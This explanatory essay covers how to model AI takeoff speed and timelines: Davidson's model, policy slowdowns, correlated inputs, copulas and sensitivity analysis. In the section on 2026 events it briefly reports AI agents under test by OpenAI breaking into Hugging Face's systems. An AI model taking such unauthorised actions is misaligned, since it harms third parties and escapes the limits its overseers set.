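In the simulations, early AGI tends to come with a fast takeoff. Yet Davidson also concluded that, if the training requirement for AGI is held fixed, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. With a wider gap between the training requirements for 20% automation and for AGI, 20% automation arrives sooner, and AI at that level then helps to develop AGI.

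A simplified model shows how both can be true. Let D be the distance in OOMs from today's largest training run to AGI, and let G be the gap. Before 20% automation, effective compute grows by 0.4 OOMs per year, which is about what Davidson expected from human investment once the share of computing used for training stops rising. During takeoff it grows 2.5 times as fast, his estimate of the average effect of AI automation, or 1 OOM per year. Then

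years until AGI = (D − G)/0.4 + G/1 = 2.5D − 1.5G.

| | D (OOMs) | G (OOMs) | Takeoff (years) | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 11.5 | 4 | 4 | 22.8 |
| Same requirement, wider gap | 11.5 | 6 | 6 | 19.8 |
| Lower requirement, narrower gap | 6.5 | 2 | 2 | 13.3 |

Widening the gap by 2 OOMs lengthens takeoff by two years but brings AGI forward by three. The trade-off is almost the same in the full model, where shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by about three. In the last row, AGI comes earlier and takeoff is faster because the requirement is lower. In the same model, then, faster takeoff goes with later AGI across draws with the same requirement, but with earlier AGI across draws with different requirements.

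The correlation between D and G determines which relation dominates across a whole sample. In the simplified model, early AGI goes with fast takeoff only if that correlation is above 0.6 times the standard deviation of G divided by the standard deviation of D. With standard deviations of 2 OOMs for G and 3 OOMs for D, the threshold is 0.4. A specified correlation of 0.5 would exceed it, but the correlation of 0.27 produced by rejection in the earlier example would not. In the full model, differences in investment growth strengthen the association between early AGI and fast takeoff, because faster growth shortens both the wait for AGI and the takeoff.

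One critic objected that Davidson's conclusion holds only under an independence assumption he had not argued for. Changing the gap while holding every other input fixed shows how the equations behave. The same relation holds in the world only if whatever slows takeoff does not also delay AGI by another route. The critic's example is a set of practical bottlenecks that make it hard to automate tasks beyond the first 20%. These bottlenecks would widen the gap, but they might also make it harder for AI to take over from human researchers, and they could make AI systems costly to adopt, so that companies would pay only for systems that are cheap to run.

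A modest side effect can reverse the conclusion. In the simplified model, suppose that whatever widens the gap from 4 to 6 OOMs also slows growth in effective compute throughout. If growth is 13% slower, AGI arrives no earlier than in the starting case, and takeoff lasts almost seven years. With any greater slowdown, takeoff is slower and AGI arrives later than in the starting case, even though the requirement has not changed.

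Davidson's wording supports a narrower claim that the objection doesn't refute. The *Takeoff speeds report* attributes the trade-off to earlier AI systems doing less to accelerate development when takeoff is fast. That mechanism can be real even if other causes sometimes outweigh it. But to update timelines after becoming convinced that takeoff will be slow, a forecaster needs the joint distribution of the gap and everything else that affects timelines. A Monte Carlo simulation could estimate the update by comparing draws with similar requirements. The estimate would depend on correlations such as the one between the gap and investment growth. Carelessly setting that correlation to zero would make AGI arrive earlier in draws with wide gaps.

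The shape of the automation curve also ties the requirements for easy tasks to the size of the gap. Suppose a forecaster raises the AGI requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 10^39 but still expects 20% automation at 10^32. The gap widens from 4 OOMs to 7, and because the curve below 20% stretches with it, the requirement for 1% automation falls from 10^30 to 10^28.5. Wake-up therefore happens sooner, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about easy tasks. A modeller could avoid this by giving the part of the curve below 20% its own input and correlating it with the gap. Davidson acknowledged that other curves would change the results somewhat.

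### How the forecasts have aged

The medians of 2043 and 2034 are forecasts from 2023. By October 2026, the dates by which Davidson's simulations gave a 1% chance of full automation had passed without it, and the 10% date in the low-requirement simulation was a few months away. Removing the draws that put full automation before October 2026 would move that simulation's median a year or two later.

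Newer data have a much larger effect in the other direction. In the original model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold per year before AI began to contribute much. A later update raised this to about 12-fold, assumed that AI could already automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, and lowered the training requirement for AGI to about 10^32 FLOP. Together these changes moved the predicted date of full automation to around 2030.

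The second change affects the dependence between inputs as well as their values. In 2023 the rejection rule excluded draws that implied AI could already automate more than a small share of tasks, which set only an upper limit on the gap at each requirement. Once AI can automate a known share of tasks, draws that imply too little automation are wrong too. If current systems were exactly at the 1% mark, for instance, the model's curve would put AGI 1.5 gaps above today's largest run. The gap would then determine the requirement, and a medium correlation between them would be far too weak.

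This also reverses the relation between takeoff and timelines. In the simplified model, let effective compute grow 12-fold per year before 20% automation and 2.5 times as fast, measured in OOMs, during takeoff. Starting from 1% automation, a gap of 4 OOMs gives a takeoff of 1.5 years and AGI after 3.3 years. A gap of 6 OOMs gives a takeoff of 2.2 years and AGI after 5 years. The slower takeoff now comes with later AGI because, for a forecaster who knows where AI is on the curve, widening the gap also raises the training requirement.

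## Representing policy responses

A government or developer may deliberately slow AI progress before AI reaches the levels that these models forecast. Such a policy response is harder to represent than a physical input such as the compute that AGI requires, which stays fixed throughout a run. The response depends on what people have already seen AI do, and it then changes what AI can do later.

A modeller can leave out policy responses and forecast progress without any deliberate slowdown. The modeller can also draw the response at random, correlated with takeoff speed, or write a rule that starts a slowdown when the simulated AI crosses some threshold.

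### Forecasting without a slowdown

Davidson guessed that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year "absent humanity choosing to go slower", and added that humanity should go slower. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began making all its forecasts on a similar condition, that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had given this little thought, and some had assumed the opposite. They consider the conditional forecasts more informative than ones that try to allow for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

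A good argument for leaving policy responses out of a forecast is that a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen if it did nothing. A forecast that already includes the government's probable reaction doesn't show this.

Publishing a forecast can also change the chance of a slowdown. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post they urged an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If developers take that advice and the date slips as a result, the forecast won't have been wrong, because it assumed no such slowdown.

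A reader who wants to know when AI will actually arrive has to account for the policy response separately. Forecasters should also specify how large a slowdown would violate the condition. Otherwise, people could disagree about whether the forecast still applies after a two-week pause at one company.

### Sampling a response correlated with takeoff speed

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a deliberate slowdown and thinks it more likely if takeoff is fast. Let Z be the speed that takeoff would have without a slowdown, rescaled to a standard normal variable so that higher values are faster. The modeller draws a second normal variable for the pressure to slow down:

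pressure = 0.4Z + √(1 − 0.4²) ε,

where ε is independent random variation. A slowdown happens in a draw if the pressure exceeds 0.524, which 30% of draws do. For a given Z, its probability is

Φ((0.4Z − 0.524) / 0.917).

The table applies this to the earlier distance-over-speed example, where the median takeoff is 5 years and one standard deviation is a factor of about 2.1.

| Takeoff without a slowdown | Z | Chance of a slowdown |
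|---|---|---|
| 2.4 years | +1 | 45% |
| 5 years | 0 | 28% |
| 10.3 years | −1 | 16% |

The 0.4 is a correlation between two normal variables. The Pearson correlation between Z and the yes-or-no result is only 0.30, because turning the pressure into a yes or no discards information. To get a correlation of 0.4 with the yes-or-no result, the modeller would need to set the correlation between the normal variables to 0.53.

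So far, the model doesn't include any effect of a slowdown on takeoff. The median takeoff is 3.6 years in draws with a slowdown and 5.8 years in draws without one, so someone who saw only the results might conclude that slowdowns make takeoff faster. The correlation represents only what prompts a slowdown, so the modeller still has to add the slowdown's effect on takeoff.

A crude fix is to double the takeoff time in every draw with a slowdown. The median takeoff time in those draws then rises to 7.2 years, longer than in the other draws. This reverses the sign of the relation between slowdowns and takeoff time, although the forecaster's belief about what prompts a slowdown hasn't changed. When asking an expert for this correlation, the modeller should therefore define takeoff time as the time takeoff would take without a slowdown.

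The next table gives the tails for three latent correlations. The chance of a slowdown is 30% in each case, and a slowdown always doubles takeoff time.

| | Takeoff under 1 year | Takeoff over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in the model | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Correlation −0.4 | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| Correlation 0 | 0.9% | 7.0% |
| Correlation +0.4 | 0.4% | 4.5% |

If the correlation is positive, slowdowns mostly affect fast takeoffs and remove two-thirds of the very short ones. If it is negative, slowdowns barely affect short takeoffs and lengthen many that are already long.

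The same example shows that "conditional on no slowdown" is ambiguous. Deleting the draws with a slowdown gives a median of 5.8 years, because fast takeoffs are overrepresented among the deleted draws. Switching the slowdown off in every draw gives a median of 5 years. The AI Futures Project's condition, that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, corresponds to switching it off. Deleting draws is appropriate for estimating what a forecaster should expect after learning that nobody will slow AI down.

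### Does fast progress make a slowdown more likely?

The case for a positive correlation is that people react to what alarms them. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects that there will soon be an attempt to "pace" AI, meaning to choose how fast it develops. He thinks policymakers may act because progress is very fast and they start to hear about AI improving itself, or because cases of misuse and loss of control keep happening. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly suggests that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. The essay is fairly pessimistic about restraint in practice, but it notes many precedents for efforts on the necessary scale once political will is strong.

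The case for a negative correlation is that institutions need time to act. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that limiting companies' compute would require legislation, which would take too long for the timelines under discussion. The commenter also said that no existing US statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps.

Fast progress could also make a response less effective. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to verify compliance. The paper describes the plan as technically sufficient if implemented today, but likely to weaken as AI capabilities or development methods advance. If training a dangerous system takes fewer chips each year,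 inspectors have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

Rivalry could also make the sign negative, because a government may refuse to slow down when it thinks a competitor is about to gain a decisive advantage. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States can slow down without losing its advantage over China, which comes mainly from having about nine times as much AI compute rather than from being a few months ahead in research. But a government could still fail to act because it wrongly fears falling behind.

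These arguments can be compared by separating the yearly chance of action from the number of years available. If a slowdown has to begin during takeoff, and the yearly rate at which one begins is h, then

chance of a slowdown = 1 − e^(−h × takeoff time).

If the hazard rate of a policy slowdown, h, is fixed at 0.1 per year, the chance of a slowdown during takeoff is 39% for a five-year takeoff and 10% for a one-year takeoff, so takeoff speed and slowdowns are negatively correlated. If h doubles whenever takeoff time halves, the chance is the same at every speed. Faster takeoff makes a slowdown more likely only if h more than doubles when takeoff time halves.

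By this measure, a latent correlation of 0.4 is a strong assumption. To produce the chances in the first table, the probability that a slowdown begins in any given year has to be about 2% in a ten-year takeoff, 6% in a five-year takeoff and 22% in a 2.4-year takeoff. The yearly rate rises almost fourfold each time takeoff time halves. This may be reasonable if faster progress brings more incidents and makes each one more alarming, but an expert who gives a correlation of 0.4 may not realise that it implies such a steep rise. This calculation doesn't apply to a slowdown that begins before takeoff, because a fast takeoff doesn't shorten the time available for it.

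### A rule inside the simulation

A rule lets the modeller represent urgency and delay separately instead of combining them in one correlation. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, compares pacing proposals by whether they depend on some condition, what safeguards they require, how they restrict the inputs to AI research, and what someone must verify to enforce them. These translate readily into a simulation. In each time step, the program

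1. updates AI capability and draws at random whether a serious incident occurs, with a probability that rises with capability;
2. checks whether capability or the incidents so far have crossed the trigger;
3. if so, draws whether anyone acts and how long they take;
4. after that delay, cuts the inputs to AI research, allowing for some evasion;
5. restores the inputs when the required safeguards exist or a time limit expires.

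A simple version shows how delay matters. Let D be the effective FLOP gap in OOMs, V the speed of takeoff in OOMs per year, d the distance covered when the trigger is reached, and L the delay in years. The slowdown reduces speed to a fraction k of its former value. If d + VL is at least D, takeoff ends before the slowdown begins. Otherwise

takeoff time = d/V + L + (D − d − VL) / (kV).

The table uses a gap of 4 OOMs, a trigger after 1 OOM, a one-year delay and a permanent halving of speed.

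| Speed (OOMs per year) | Takeoff without a response | Slowdown begins | Takeoff with a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 years | after 3.5 years | 16.5 years |
| 0.8 | 5 years | after 2.25 years | 7.75 years |
| 2 | 2 years | after 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 4 | 1 year | too late | 1 year |

Every run reaches the trigger and governments try to act, but their response lengthens the slowest takeoff by 65% and doesn't affect the fastest. A takeoff of less than a year ends before a one-year delay does, so the rule leaves the 1.3% chance of such a takeoff unchanged. Sampling a response with a correlation of +0.4 reduced that chance to 0.4%, but only by counting responses that would arrive too late.

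A serious incident can have the opposite effect. If it cuts the delay to three months, the slowdown in the fastest run begins after half a year and takeoff lasts 1.5 years. Whether fast takeoffs face more or less restraint depends on how often incidents happen early enough, which the simulation can calculate from the modeller's assumptions.

A policy's cut should apply to an input such as research compute, so that the model's equations determine the effect on progress. Since August, the AI Futures Project's model has explicitly simulated the leading company's training run, partly to predict the effects of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) combines a theory linking compute to time horizons with OpenAI's forecasts of its compute to estimate how much delay a compute slowdown would cause. The same method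 applies whether regulation or a shortage of money causes the slowdown.

The form of the policy also matters. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the simplest option is a mandated temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on running existing models. Research compute would then fall to zero. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose limiting the share of compute devoted to improving capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities research, so the cap causes a one-time cut in research compute by a factor of about four. Research compute can then keep growing with the company's total compute, so modelling the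 cap as a permanently lower growth rate would exaggerate the delay.

A slowdown may also make later progress faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that compute and unused algorithms accumulate during a long pause, so a single project that broke the agreement could have superintelligence within a week. If the slowdown in the 0.8-OOM run above ends after three years, takeoff lasts 6.5 years. If developers have also stored half of the 1.2 OOMs of progress they gave up, and can use it immediately, takeoff lasts 5.75 years, which halves the delay.

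How much training compute and algorithmic progress can accumulate depends on the policy. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal to stop producing chips that can train new models, perhaps for ten years, and to make chips that can only run existing ones. That would limit the accumulation of training compute but not algorithmic progress.

If the simulation includes several countries, a slowdown in one should affect progress in the others. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. A model that slows American developers but leaves Chinese progress unchanged would therefore close the gap too quickly.

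All these estimates describe what happens after a slowdown begins. A modeller also needs the probability that one begins at each speed of AI progress, which the AI Futures Project decided not to forecast. Modellers still have to estimate this by judgement, with a little help from recent events.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, OpenAI paused part of its training, and in late September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models.

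The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to slow the training of new models, but according to Nautilus, the United States and China had refused as of November to slow AI through regulation. A simulation should give developers and governments separate triggers and delays, because a single "policy response" would combine a developer response that has already happened with a government response that hasn't.

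The pauses support the argument that incidents prompt action, at least by the company responsible. They provide much less evidence about the correlation with takeoff speed. Progress was fast all year, so there is no comparable period of slow progress to show whether developers would have reacted less. There were also only a few pauses, mostly at one company that had just been publicly embarrassed.

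Their effect on capabilities is also unclear. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, so the September pause did not hold up new models for long. ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on research inputs from delays in releasing finished models, which don't slow the growth of capabilities. A modeller should count the training pauses as slowdowns, but count a delayed release only if it also holds up research.

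### Choosing consistent combinations by hand

Scenario writers avoid having to specify correlations by deciding which developments belong together. The think tank CFG did this systematically for *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its team listed 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the United States and China are in an escalating AI race. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, adopt a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced models.

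Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 combinations of answers. The team checked pairs and triplets of answers, discarded combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into roughly ten scenarios. For example, it ruled out an escalating US–China race without automated AI research, because governments would be unlikely to treat AI as a national security priority without rapid gains in research.

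Ruling out a combination creates a correlation, as Davidson's rejection rule did. If the two answers start out independent, each with a 50% chance of "yes", the exclusion gives them a correlation of 0.5. It also raises the chance of automated research from 50% to 67% and lowers the chance of a race from 50% to 33%. These side effects don't matter for CFG's purpose, because it was selecting scenarios for policymakers and assigned no such probabilities, but they would matter to a modeller who used the exclusions in a Monte Carlo simulation.

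CFG also left out some plausible combinations because they were less useful for policy. A forecaster should keep these, since they could still happen.

The team chose the nine questions to be as causally independent as possible and left out factors further back in the causal chain, such as public backlash. CFG expected backlash to make both an end to scaling and a safety agreement more likely, so it is effectively a latent driver of both. A modeller who wanted policy responses to vary with public opinion would add it back.

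Other groups write a single detailed scenario. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction, so the ten years are not an estimate of how long a typical slowdown would last. *AI 2027* was not a central estimate either; Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

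A single scenario can reveal a dependence that a sampler omits. Davidson's simulations mostly pair late AGI with slow takeoff. In its criticism of *AI 2040*, Forethought describes the opposite combination, in which policy delays superintelligence and takeoff is then extremely fast because compute and algorithms have accumulated. A modeller can check whether any draws resemble this scenario. If none do, the simulation probably has no way to accumulate compute and algorithmic progress during a slowdown, and adjusting the correlation between takeoff speed and policy won't add one.

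## Checking the sample and testing how much the correlations matter

To catch programming errors, the modeller should check the draws before running the model. The next step is to test how much the forecast depends on the correlations, because these are guesses even if the code is correct.

### Checks on the draws

The modeller should first compare each input's sampled percentiles with its specification. About 5% of draws should fall below the intended 5th percentile. A large difference usually means the program defines a parameter differently than the modeller assumed. For example, if someone enters 3, meaning 3 OOMs, as the standard deviation in a function that uses natural logarithms, the draws will have a standard deviation of only 1.3 OOMs. This check would also show whether a copy of the Full Takeoff Model treats Davidson's extreme values as hard limits or as 5th and 95th percentiles.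 After Iman–Conover reordering, each input should still have exactly the same values.

The modeller then calculates the Spearman correlation for every pair of inputs in the sample and compares it with the target. This reveals reversed signs, columns in the wrong order, Kendall values entered as Spearman values, and matrices that the software repaired without a warning. The target should be the experts' original matrix, because a sample that matches a repaired matrix can still differ from what the experts specified.

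Scatter plots can show faults that a correlation can't. *Working With Samples*, a guide to the Python library aggregate, plots two samples with the same normal marginals and zero correlation. The inputs are independent in the sample made with a normal reference distribution, but not in the one made with a t distribution. Plots also show impossible combinations. Suppose the distance from today's largest training run to AGI is normal with a mean of 11.5 OOMs and a standard deviation of 3, and the effective FLOP gap is normal with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If the two are independent, the gap is wider than the whole distance in 1.3% of draws, which would mean that AI could already do 20% of cognitive tasks. The gap is below zero in about another 0.4%. Thirty inputs would need 435 plots, so it is more practical to write each rule as a test, count the draws that break it, and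 plot only the most important pairs.

A modeller who rejects any draws has to repeat all these checks on the remaining draws, because rejection can change both the marginals and the correlations. A run that crashes or never reaches the capability level in question is in effect a rejected draw too.

According to aggregate, some Iman–Conover programs output rows in a particular order, so the first 1,000 rows of a larger sample may not be a random selection. A modeller running only part of a sample should shuffle the rows first. Even then, the smaller sample won't match the target correlations as closely as the full one.

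### How large a discrepancy chance can produce

Some differences between the sample correlations and their targets are only random error. If two inputs are independent, the standard error (typical random error) of their sample rank correlation is 1/√(n − 1) for n independent draws, or about 0.03 for 1,000 draws and 0.01 for 10,000. A significance formula in Analytica's *RankCorrel* gives a similar answer. With 10,000 draws, independent inputs would produce a correlation more than 0.02 from zero about 5% of the time.

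A modeller who checks 435 pairs should therefore expect about 20 errors larger than 0.02, and the largest will usually be about 0.03. An error of 0.05 is five standard errors, so it almost certainly has a cause other than chance. *squigglepy* would accept it, because its default tolerance is 0.05.

The standard error of an estimated probability p is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 10,000 draws, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points for a probability of 10%, so the estimate will usually fall between 9.4% and 10.6%. For a probability of 1%, it is 0.1 points, a tenth of the probability. When the modeller looks only at a subset of the draws, such as those with early AGI, n is the number of draws in that subset. If 1,000 draws qualify, the standard error of a 10% probability among them is almost a full percentage point.

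These formulas assume independent draws, so they may not apply to reordered or Latin hypercube samples.

More draws make tail probabilities more precise, but there is little point in using them to match correlations that are only rough judgements.

### Rerunning the model with other correlations

The modeller can measure the effect of the correlations by running the model with independent inputs, with the assessed correlations, and with stronger ones. Using the same random seed for each run makes the comparison less noisy. Strengthening the correlations can make the correlation matrix invalid, but scaling them all down by the same factor never does.

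Medians alone can hide how much the correlations matter. The next table applies the simplified model from the Full Takeoff Model section to the distance and gap above. In that model, the wait for AGI is 2.5 × distance − 1.5 × gap, and takeoff lasts one year per OOM of gap. For simplicity, the table includes the impossible draws, which make up less than 2% of each row.

| Correlation between distance and gap | Median years until AGI | 10th percentile | AGI within 15 years | Takeoff under 2 years | Both |
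|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 22.8 | 12.7 | 16% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 (assessed) | 22.8 | 14.2 | 12% | 9% | 2.0% |
| 0.75 (stronger) | 22.8 | 15.1 | 10% | 9% | 3.4% |

The median wait and the whole distribution of takeoff times are the same in every row. As the correlation rises, AGI within 15 years becomes less likely, but the combination of early AGI and a takeoff under two years becomes more than six times as likely. Someone preparing for that combination could not tell from the medians that its probability depends on the correlation, and the 10th percentile would make stronger correlation look safer.

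The modeller should also rerun the model with the same assessed correlations but a different copula. In the distance-over-speed example, switching to a t copula mattered most when the correlation was positive.

Clemen and Reilly's study of an aircraft purchase is a good model for this kind of test. They first ran 10,000 simulations with their assessed correlations and 10,000 with independent inputs. Average profit was almost identical, at $12,417 with the correlations and $12,426 without them, but ignoring the correlations overstated the standard deviation by 17% ($23,628 instead of $20,206).

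They then looked for the most extreme results that any valid matrix could give. They generated 10,000 random matrices, kept the 114 that were valid but close to being invalid, ran the simulation with each, and adjusted the most extreme ones by hand. The standard deviation of profit ranged from $9,493 to $45,215. The search was heuristic, so the true range is at least that wide.

Their other sensitivity test used the shifts of 0.25 described earlier. They left the two zero correlations alone because these represented a belief about the problem's structure, not an error-prone estimate. They ran 3,500 trials for each of the 76 valid matrices, and the averages settled to within 1.5% by about 2,000 trials. The standard deviation varied much less than in the search for extremes, but average profit still ranged from $10,677 to $15,388. So average profit was sensitive to the correlations, even though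 the averages with and without dependence were close.

A takeoff model needs two changes to this procedure. Clemen and Reilly summarised each run by its mean and standard deviation, but an AI forecaster should also record tail and joint probabilities. Testing every combination of correlations, as they did, becomes impractical in a larger model. Four correlations at three levels give 81 matrices, but 15 correlations would give more than 14 million. A modeller can instead try a hundred or so random sets of shifts, plus a few in which all the correlations move together, because experts may share a bias. The Babson students, for instance, mostly underestimated strong correlations.

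Clemen and Reilly cite Smith, Ryan and Evans, who found that modellers can ignore correlations that are weak, or that involve inputs with little uncertainty or little influence on the result. They also describe Lacke's study of cancer screening, in which lowering the correlations from 0.90 to 0.50 did not change the ranking of the four best policies. If a forecast is meant to inform a decision, the modeller should check whether changing the correlations changes the decision as well as the numbers.

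### Why varying one input at a time misleads

Modellers also want to know which inputs account for most of the uncertainty. They often vary one input while holding the others at their best guesses. Epoch AI offers a parameter importance analysis for Davidson's model, which it describes as superficial. When inputs are correlated, varying one input at a time tests combinations the modeller considers unlikely, such as a very high training requirement with an average gap. It also leaves out what one input's value implies about the others.

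A better version samples the other inputs instead of fixing them. METR did this for its eight-parameter model, plotting the median date of 99% automation of AI research against each parameter. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining simulations, warns that two common plots of this type are unsuitable for correlated inputs because they use only the marginal distributions. METR drew its parameters independently, so the warning doesn't apply to its plots.

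Plots of one parameter at a time can miss outcomes that require extreme values of two parameters at once. Severe diminishing returns to research moved METR's median only to 2034, and slow automation moved it past 2036 only near the top of its range. METR concluded that a date after 2036 would need both. Suppose each parameter has a 10% chance of being high enough. Both are that high in 1% of draws if they are independent, but in 3.2% under a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5. The probability of a late date could therefore depend heavily on a correlation that neither plot shows.

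### Sobol indices and Shapley effects

Sobol indices measure how much of the variance in a model's output comes from each input. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the modeller learned only that input's value. Its total index is the share that would remain, on average, if the modeller learned the value of every other input. When inputs are independent, the two indices differ only because inputs interact in the model's equations.

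Correlation changes both indices even if the equations have no interactions. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) gives formulas for the sum of two normal inputs. These apply to the distance-over-speed example, where log takeoff time is log distance minus log speed, with standard deviations of 0.6 for log distance and 0.4 for log speed.

| Correlation | First-order: distance | First-order: speed | Total: distance | Total: speed | Shapley: distance | Shapley: speed |
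|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 84% | 64% | 36% | 16% | 60% | 40% |
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 31% | 69% | 31% |
| +0.5 | 57% | 4% | 96% | 43% | 77% | 23% |

With a correlation of −0.5, the first-order indices add up to almost 150% and the total indices to about 50%, so neither set divides the variance into shares. A modeller who learns the distance also learns something about the speed, so the first-order indices count the same information twice.

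Speed (bottom row) has a first-order index of only 4% because learning that speed is high also suggests that the distance is long, and the two effects on takeoff time nearly cancel. Once the modeller knows the distance, speed explains all the remaining variance, which is 43% of the original, so the low index is not a reason to treat speed as a constant.

Shapley effects divide the output's variance among the inputs by averaging over every order in which we could learn them. In each order, an input is credited with the fall in variance when we learn it. In the bottom row, distance gets 57% if we learn it first and 96% if we learn it second, so its Shapley effect is the average, 77%. Speed gets 4% if we learn it first and 43% if second, an average of 23%.

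The method comes from a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Owen and Prieur (2016) argue in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that it suits correlated inputs because the shares are never negative and always add up to the total variance. A rival method extends the usual decomposition of variance to dependent inputs, but it can give negative shares, and its assumptions fail when some combinations of inputs are impossible. Shapley effects still work in that case, so a modeller can use them after rejecting draws. They are also the same whether a training requirement is expressed in FLOP or in OOMs.

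The scale of the output matters. The variance of takeoff time in years comes largely from very slow takeoffs, so a forecaster can learn little about fast ones by analysing it. To study fast takeoffs, the forecaster can instead divide the variance of a yes-or-no output, such as whether takeoff lasts less than a year.

An input's Shapley effect is the share of the output's variance attributed to it, which can be above zero even if changing that input in the model wouldn't change the output. In an example from Iooss and Prieur, the output equals the first input, and the model doesn't use the second input, which has a correlation of ρ with the first. The second input still gets a share of ρ²/2, or 32% if the correlation is 0.8. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (Hirono and Goda, 2026) explains that Shapley effects combine the contributions of the model's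 equations and the dependence between inputs, without separating them. A government that wants to know whether limiting hiring would slow AI progress should change hiring in the model and rerun it, since hiring's Shapley effect may mostly reflect its correlation with investment.

The calculation can also take a lot of computing time, because thirty inputs have more than a billion possible subsets. A modeller can average over a random selection of orders, or replace a slow model with a fast approximation, but the approximation has to be accurate. In a test with three inputs, Iooss and Prieur got good estimates from an approximation based on 200 runs of the original model, and much less precise ones from 50 or 100. A modeller can also group related inputs to reduce the number of subsets. Five groups have only 31 to evaluate.

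### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

If nobody can estimate a correlation, the modeller can ask what range of results any dependence at all could produce. For two events with probabilities p and q, the probability that both happen lies between

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q).

These are called the Fréchet bounds. In the middle row of the table of arrival dates and takeoff times, AGI comes within 15 years in 12% of draws and takeoff lasts under two years in 9%. Based on those two figures alone, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0% to 9%. Applying the same formula to every pair of percentiles gives bounds on a copula. Two inputs reach the upper bound if their percentiles are always equal, and the lower bound if their percentiles always add up to 100.

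Tail probabilities can be more extreme than these two copulas give. In the distance-over-speed example, the chance of a takeoff in under a year is 5.4% when distance and speed have a correlation of −1, but other forms of dependence can make it higher. A takeoff can last less than a year only if the distance in OOMs is smaller than the speed in OOMs per year, which requires either a distance below 1.6 or a speed above 1.6. These have probabilities of 6.3% and 4.2%, so the chance of such a takeoff can't exceed 10.5%. Other cut-offs also give valid upper limits, but 1.6 gives very nearly the lowest.

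*Improved Algorithms for Computing Worst Value-at-Risk* (2015), a paper on estimating extreme losses, attributes bounds of this kind to Makarov, who proved that some joint distribution reaches them. Perfect negative correlation doesn't reach the bound here because it pairs the shortest distances with the highest speeds, giving takeoffs far shorter than one year. The worst case instead pairs the shortest distances with speeds just high enough to bring takeoff under a year, and the highest speeds with longer distances.

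With more than two inputs, modellers can approximate the worst case for a sum with the rearrangement algorithm, which Puccetti and Rüschendorf introduced in 2012. To find the highest possible 99th percentile of a total, the modeller

1. takes the largest 1% of values of each input and puts them in a table with one column per input;
2. shuffles each column;
3. reorders one column so that its largest value is in the row where the other columns have the smallest sum, its next largest in the row with the next smallest sum, and so on;
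4. does the same for each of the other columns, and repeats the process until the smallest row total stops rising.

That smallest total approximates the highest possible 99th percentile. An example in aggregate applies the algorithm to three lognormal inputs with means of 10 and standard deviations of 10, 20 and 30. The 99th percentile of their sum is 242.5 if the inputs are perfectly correlated and about 353 in the worst arrangement, which is 45% higher. No one has proved that the algorithm always finds the worst case, but it has performed well in tests with known answers.

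The bounds are often wide because they use only the marginals. They allow arrangements that no plausible mechanism would produce, such as the carefully matched distances and speeds above. Each threshold also has its own worst case, so a single joint distribution usually can't reach the bounds for both a one-year and a two-year takeoff. *On Majorization in Dependence Modeling* (Preischl, 2017) extends the algorithm to some functions other than sums. In a full takeoff simulation, however, the modeller would have to rerun the model for each new arrangement.

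Bounds are most useful when both support the same decision. If a safety measure is worth adopting at both 0% and 10.5%, nobody needs to estimate the correlation. If the bounds support different decisions, the modeller can narrow the range by adding an assumption they believe, such as that the correlation is not negative.

### What to publish

The modeller should publish the correlation matrix, state whether its entries are Spearman, Kendall or Pearson correlations, and give a reason for each important one, so that other people can check the assumed dependence between inputs. To reproduce the sample, they also need the copula, the rejection rules, the random seed and the version of the code.

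The joint draws are even more useful. A file with one row per run, containing every input and output, lets readers calculate any conditional probability. It should include and label the rejected draws and the runs that never reached AGI. A file with 10,000 rows and 40 columns is small, at only 400,000 numbers.

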